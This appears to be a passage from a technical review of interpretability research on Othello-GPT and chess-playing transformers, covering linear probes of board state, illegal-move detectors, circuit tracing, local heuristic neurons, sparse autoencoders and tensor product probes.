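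The attack was weak against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, succeeding 54% of the time, compared with 67% for random legal moves. It made the probe less accurate, but only 14% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe decoded. Misreading the board as the probe did would therefore not explain most of the illegal moves.

Training the probe together with the model also made little difference to the model's play, which suggests that making the board easier to decode does not by itself improve the moves. The probe's accuracy on the last layer of the 10-million-game model rose from 95.5% to 100.0%, but the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.9% and the variant attack still succeeded over 99% of the time.

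The third result is a comparison of two gradients at the last layer, one for the probe's error and one for the move prediction's error. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would increase that error most quickly. The two gradients had an average cosine similarity between 0.00 and 0.03 across the 24 models, so they were nearly at right angles. One might expect them to be similar if both errors depended on the same information.

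Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the models, which goes further than this evidence allows. We should least expect the board to matter in the last layer, since only the matrix that scores the next token comes after it. In the Othello network that Hazineh and colleagues edited, changing the board had an effect in the middle layers but not in the last two, where the board was still readable. A chess model could likewise use the board in its middle layers to choose a move, then keep an unused copy to the end. Averaging the similarity could also hide a connection, because positions where the gradients agree would cancel out positions where they oppose each other.

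The experiments show that a last-layer probe poorly predicts whether a chess model will move legally. Testing whether the decoded board causally affects the model's moves would require editing it in earlier layers, as Karvonen did with some success in other chess models.

### Rule violations in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT trained on random games passes the compression test but still occasionally makes illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 complete games by sampling each move from its predictions, and 11.5% of them contained an illegal move. They also report a cumulative error rate of 7.1% by move 58, calculated from the network's probabilities. This figure is lower partly because it averages only over games that had stayed legal. The two figures imply an error rate of only 0.1% to 0.2% per move.

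They then asked whether the network's activations reveal that a move is illegal. To get enough examples, they took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one. The illegal move could be to an occupied square, capture nothing, or be legal only for the other player. A linear probe read the activation at that move, two layers before the end of the network.

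The probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. A second probe, which also had to name the type of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Both scores are well below the 99.4% accuracy of a board probe on the same layer. The gap is not too surprising, since whether a move captures anything depends on a combination of squares, which a weighted sum may not be able to compute. Some of the probes' success may come from simple regularities, such as squares near the centre usually being occupied late in the game. A baseline that used only the square and the move number would test this.

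Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It works in three steps:

1. Measure how far the activation z travels from one move to the next, d = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖.
2. Compare this distance with its average at the same point in legal games.
3. Give a move a high score if the distances become unusually short from that move on, using four distances on each side.

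They report its performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The distance detector scored 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the linear probe. The distance detector did better on moves that capture nothing (0.76) than on moves to occupied squares (0.60). Using sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations raised its overall score to about 0.75.

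The signal is real but far too weak to monitor the network's play. At the researchers' chosen threshold, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 is illegal, fewer than one flagged move in 200 would be illegal. The detector also has to wait for three further moves. Because the researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, the result does not establish that the network's own mistakes produce the same signal.

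### How a readable board and illegal moves can coexist

A probe's accuracy is an average over ordinary games and over squares, most of which are easy, but an illegal move may depend on a single square in an unusual position. The probe also discards everything in the activation except the board, while the later layers receive all of it. The model's predictions can therefore depend on the order of the moves or the length of the game as well as on the board. It can predict different continuations for two move lists that lead to the same position, even if the probe decodes the same board from both.

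A network can also represent the board correctly but apply the rules wrongly. Balogh and Jelasity sorted their models' illegal moves by type. Only two types, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model has the board wrong. The most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check, and breaking more complex rules such as those for castling. Models trained on random games had the most trouble with the king, whose legal moves depend on every square the opponent attacks. A network that relies on many partial rules, each valid in most positions, could make errors like these even if it located every piece correctly.

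The successful edits to single discs are strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses the board. Its few illegal moves per thousand rule out only the stronger claim that the board and the exact rules fully determine its predictions. In chess, one could locate the failure by decoding the board from the middle layers just before an illegal move. If the decoded board is wrong, correcting it should make the move legal. If it is already right, the later layers must be using it incorrectly.

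## Tracing how the network computes the decoded state

A probe can decode the board from Othello-GPT, and edits along the probe's directions can change the predicted moves, but these results don't show how the network computed the board state. Researchers investigate this by tracing the decoded information back to the attention heads and neurons that produced it, which is much easier with a linear probe than with a nonlinear one.

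### Splitting a probe's score into its sources

The residual stream is a running sum, so the activation x that a probe reads is the token's starting vector e plus the outputs of all the attention heads (a_i) and MLPs (m_j) so far. Taking the dot product with a probe's weight vector w gives

w·x = w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_j

If the score for "D4 is mine" is 6 and the MLP in one layer contributes 5 of it, most of the evidence for that reading comes from that MLP. Each component's contribution can be split further, because a head's output is a weighted sum over earlier moves, and an MLP's output is a sum over its 2,048 neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. A nonlinear probe's score can't be split this way, because the effect of one component on the score depends on all the others.

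The split shows which component wrote the information, but not what caused it to. To find the cause, researchers also compare a neuron's input weights with the probe's directions to see which squares, in which states, would activate the neuron.

### Detecting empty squares

A square never becomes empty again after someone plays on it, so to find the empty squares, the network only has to know which moves have occurred. Nanda and colleagues traced this computation to the attention heads in the first layer, which copy information about earlier moves to the current position. They calculated from the weights alone what a head writes when it attends to a move m:

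played(m) = Emb(m) · V · O

Emb(m) is the vector for the move, and V and O are the two matrices that a head applies to what it copies. If the probe's "empty" direction for a square means "nobody has played here", it should point away from this vector. The average cosine similarity over the 60 playable squares was −0.862. Cao and colleagues give about 0.035 as the typical magnitude for two random directions in 512 dimensions.

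Evidence from the activations is consistent with evidence from the weights. Before the first attention step, when the residual stream reflects only the latest move, a probe classified squares as empty or occupied with 76.8% accuracy. Between that step and the first MLP, the accuracy was 98.9%. Nanda and colleagues also compared 4,569 partial games that included a move on A4 with versions in which another legal move replaced it. The outputs of particular first-layer heads changed the probe's estimate of whether A4 was empty, and which heads did so depended on which player had moved there.

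This is better evidence about how the network works than a probe score, because we can predict from the weights what the probe should find. But it covers only whether a square is empty, which is the easiest part of the board state to compute because flips don't affect it.

### Owners and flips

Some heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. Each head switches between even and odd positions in the move list as the turn changes. These heads can supply a record of who placed each disc, in terms of "mine" and "yours", without ever computing whether the disc is black or white.

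The flips are harder to compute. A person would update the board after every move. In a transformer, each token position can use only what earlier positions had computed by the layer below, so it cannot start from the finished board of the previous move. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight.

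The "flipped" direction, which marks the discs that the latest move turned over, may be part of how the network computes the board state. A disc belongs to whoever last placed or flipped it, so at a later position the network could find its owner by looking up the most recent move that affected its square. Nanda and colleagues call the direction a hint about the rest of the computation but do not test this mechanism. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, cites 2025 work by Jim Maar that describes circuits that carry ownership changes from one move to later ones.

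The decoded board responds to individual flips. Cao and colleagues collected 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc, and paired each with another legal move in the same position that does not flip that disc. The probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" on that disc differed by 13.98 between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of more than a million. The probe was fitted on most of these games, but the gap is so large that this probably matters little.

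Computation at earlier moves seems to help with later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares a normal Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward computation at one move for helping to predict later moves. The board state was much harder to decode from the myopic network. But that network also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well, so the board state may have been harder to decode because the network learned less well in general.

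### Legal moves before the full board

If the network computed the board before the legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe classifies all 64 squares correctly with the first at which the network's final matrix, applied to that layer's output, ranks all the legal moves at the top. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes complete at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

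Requiring every square to be correct is strict, since one wrong square in a far corner may not affect any legal move. But the pattern remained when only 90% of the squares had to be correct, or only the squares that make the current moves legal.

Their explanation is that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in the game, few squares are empty, and a larger share of them are legal moves. If every empty square were legal, the "empty" signal from the first layer would be enough. Edits to the decoded board still change the predictions at this stage, so the network still uses the board. It may make a rough prediction by a simpler method, then correct it with the board in later layers. Alternatively, the probe may recover the network's record of the board imperfectly in the early layers, in which case some of the delay would come from the probe.

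### A collection of local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, propose that the network computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. Their main example is a neuron in layer 1 (they number the layers from 0 to 7). It implements roughly this rule:

If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

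An earlier neuron suppresses the first one if B4 is empty. Three attention heads pass the earlier neuron information about whether B4 has appeared in the list of moves.

The rule is a good guess, but it can be wrong. A legal move on A4 must capture something, and if B4 and C4 are both occupied, the captured discs may well lie along that row. When they don't, the neuron pushes the board state in the wrong direction. The network then takes more layers to reach the right state, but usually gets there. The decoded state of a square also fluctuates between layers, as one would expect if the network summed the outputs of many fallible rules. This neuron's rule applies only to this row, so the network needs other neurons for the same pattern elsewhere.

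Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in the neurons used to choose moves. There are 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, or 15 to 18 per square. They found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns making one particular move legal, with F1 scores above 0.99 on 60,000 boards. The neurons from this group in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns.

Switching off one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the other moves. Because the effect is so small, other components must also support the same move. In the last layer, switching off such neurons raised the probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues suggest that these late neurons lower the probability of moves that are already too likely, because every legal move in a random game should be equally probable. Other neurons respond mainly to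 the move number, which could help rule out moves that cannot be legal yet, such as corners in the first few moves.

### Finding the rules automatically

Singh and colleagues extended this search to every neuron with decision trees, which predict a number by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method has three steps:

1. Describe each position by the state of every square (mine, yours or empty), the latest move and the discs it flipped.
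2. Fit a tree with at most four questions in a row to predict how active a neuron is, using 6,000 games.
3. Turn the paths that lead to high activity into a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine" (they number the rows from 0).

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6.

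They also tested whether a rule describes what its neurons do. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one diagonal and one row. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the second was. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the move lost most of its probability, for the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4.

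| Share of the original probability left | First pattern present | Second pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Under 5% | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| Under 1% | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern. Singh and colleagues describe the difference as five- to tenfold, but that holds only for the stricter thresholds and with the 12 playable squares near the centre excluded. The average fall in probability was only twice as large (0.062 against 0.031). In about two-thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the rules found so far explain only part of how the network recognises a legal move. Long rules are probably among those missing, because a tree with four questions cannot express a condition on five squares.

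### Whether local rules contradict a board representation

These findings are compatible with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board, and mostly describe how it builds and uses that representation. The rule about A4 writes to the same directions that the probe reads. The trees for layer 5 take the board state as input, and worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the probe's readings instead of the true board. Earlier neurons therefore seem to assemble the board and later ones to check it for legal moves, although the two stages overlap.

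The local rules are evidence against the idea that the network learned one compact procedure for Othello. Othello-GPT appears to have learned many separate versions of the capturing rule, some of them only approximately right, whereas a short program can define the rule once and apply it in every direction from every square.

Even this conclusion is uncertain, because Lin and colleagues say they cannot exclude a compact algorithm that runs alongside the rules. In the discussion below their post, one reader argues that any algorithm would look like many local checks if all its steps ran in parallel. A program that loops over the board also performs many local checks, and one can tell only from the source code that they follow from one instruction. On this view, the question is whether a short description could generate all the network's rules. One sentence could describe them all if the rule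 for A4 had an exact counterpart in every row, but not if each rule had its own exceptions. Another reader points out that the network has to check every square in a single pass, so separate neurons for separate squares may be close to the best it can do.

A probe can still have found a representation if the network computes the board state with approximate rules, because the definition of a world model by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg places no condition on how the network arrives at that state. The use of approximate rules matters more for predicting errors, since such rules should fail on boards that are rare in training.

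### What autoencoders find without board labels

The tracing so far starts from directions that researchers found with labels, and a poor choice of labels hid the linear board at first. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without labels. They approximate each activation as

x ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i + b

where the d_i are thousands of learned directions and b is a constant vector. The training penalises using many features at once, so most of the strengths f_i(x) are zero for any one activation. The hope is that each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a disc on D4.

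In Othello, linear probes could read 180 square states well (three for each of the 60 squares outside the central four). An early sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features had a single feature that detected the state well for only 9 of these, all of them empty squares. Changes to the training raised the number to 33. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* suggests that these numbers were low partly because the test counted a state only if a single feature matched it.

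There is good reason not to expect a separate feature for each square. If discs of one colour often appear in a row, one feature for the whole row uses fewer active features than one for each disc. Such a feature would detect any single square poorly, since it would miss every board where the square is filled but the row is not. When it is active, though, it reliably indicates the state of several squares.

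Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore used two scores. Coverage takes the best single feature for each square state and averages their F1 scores. Reconstruction combines features in three steps:

1. On 1,000 games, find every square state that a feature indicates with at least 95% precision.
2. On another 1,000 games, mark a square state as present if any of its features is active.
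3. Compare the resulting board with the true one, ignoring empty squares.

They trained over 500 autoencoders for each game, using Othello-GPT and an eight-layer chess model. The table gives the best scores.

| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
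| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The features contain most of the board state, but it is spread over many of them. Scores are low with random weights, so this encoding depends on what the network learned. The coverage scores for Othello may also understate how much of the board the features capture. Cao and colleagues report that the scoring software ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 states, so an autoencoder can score at most 0.667.

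The features are also independent evidence for the relative encoding. They typically track properties from the viewpoint of the player to move, such as "my king is pinned", although nobody had built that viewpoint into the autoencoders.

These results still partly depend on labels, because Karvonen and colleagues needed the true boards to work out what each feature meant. Without those boards, it would have been hard to recognise the board state in thousands of partial patterns. The outcome also depends on the type of autoencoder. When Cao and colleagues compared eight types, reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The autoencoders had roughly 220 features active at a time, many more than the 64 that could describe the board with one feature per square.

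Autoencoders can still reveal features that a board probe is not designed to find. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports early-layer features for fixed properties such as the edges of the board, and deeper-layer features for changes to discs. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) applied related methods to a network for 6 by 6 Othello, and used decision trees to test which features follow simple rules. In a version that replaces the network's MLPs, the share of features matching a rule almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) fell from 58.1% in the first layer to 1.8% in the last. With the replacements, the network predicted legal moves nearly as well, so poor reconstruction does not explain the decline. Some late features may follow rules that Zhang's list of game properties could not express.

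### A shared code for squares and owners

A linear probe treats "D4 is mine" and "D5 is mine" as unrelated directions, though both involve the same owner and the squares are neighbours. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, tests whether the 192 directions have common parts. Its probe learns one vector r_s for each square and one vector f_c for each state (mine, yours or empty), and scores each combination by

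score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c, where B = M(h)

Here h is the activation, and M is a learned linear map that turns it into a table of numbers, B. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, B is a 52 by 2 table, and the probe has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. It still reaches 99% accuracy, and Cao and colleagues measured 99.2% against 99.4% for a linear probe on the same data. Two numbers are enough for three states because one can separate empty from occupied squares and the other mine from yours.

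After training, r_s and f_c are fixed, so each score is still a weighted sum of the numbers in h. The new probe is therefore a linear probe whose weight vectors have to be built from shared parts. These vectors closely match those of separately trained linear probes. This is expected with 64 numbers per square, because every square can then have its own independent code and the probe only rewrites the ordinary probes in another form. The match remains high with 56 numbers per square, which is more informative because the squares then have to share.

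Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg also checked whether any compression of the linear probes would work as well as the new probe. They reduced the matrix of linear probes to its main components. With the same number of parameters as the new probe, the compressed matrix was only 85% accurate, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. This comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because they trained it to predict the board but did not train the matrix further after compressing it.

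The vectors for the squares provide stronger evidence of structure. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's own belong to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors are. Replacing Othello-GPT's activations with random codes for the same boards reduced this to 24%, so some of the geometry comes from which boards occur in play, but not all of it.

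Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that single directions may be projections of a more structured code. They do not claim that Othello-GPT stores squares and owners separately or multiplies them together. A researcher also has to guess the structure of such a code before fitting a probe for it. Even if the whole board shares a code, the network could work out each part of the board separately, since the neuron for A4 applies its rule to one row.
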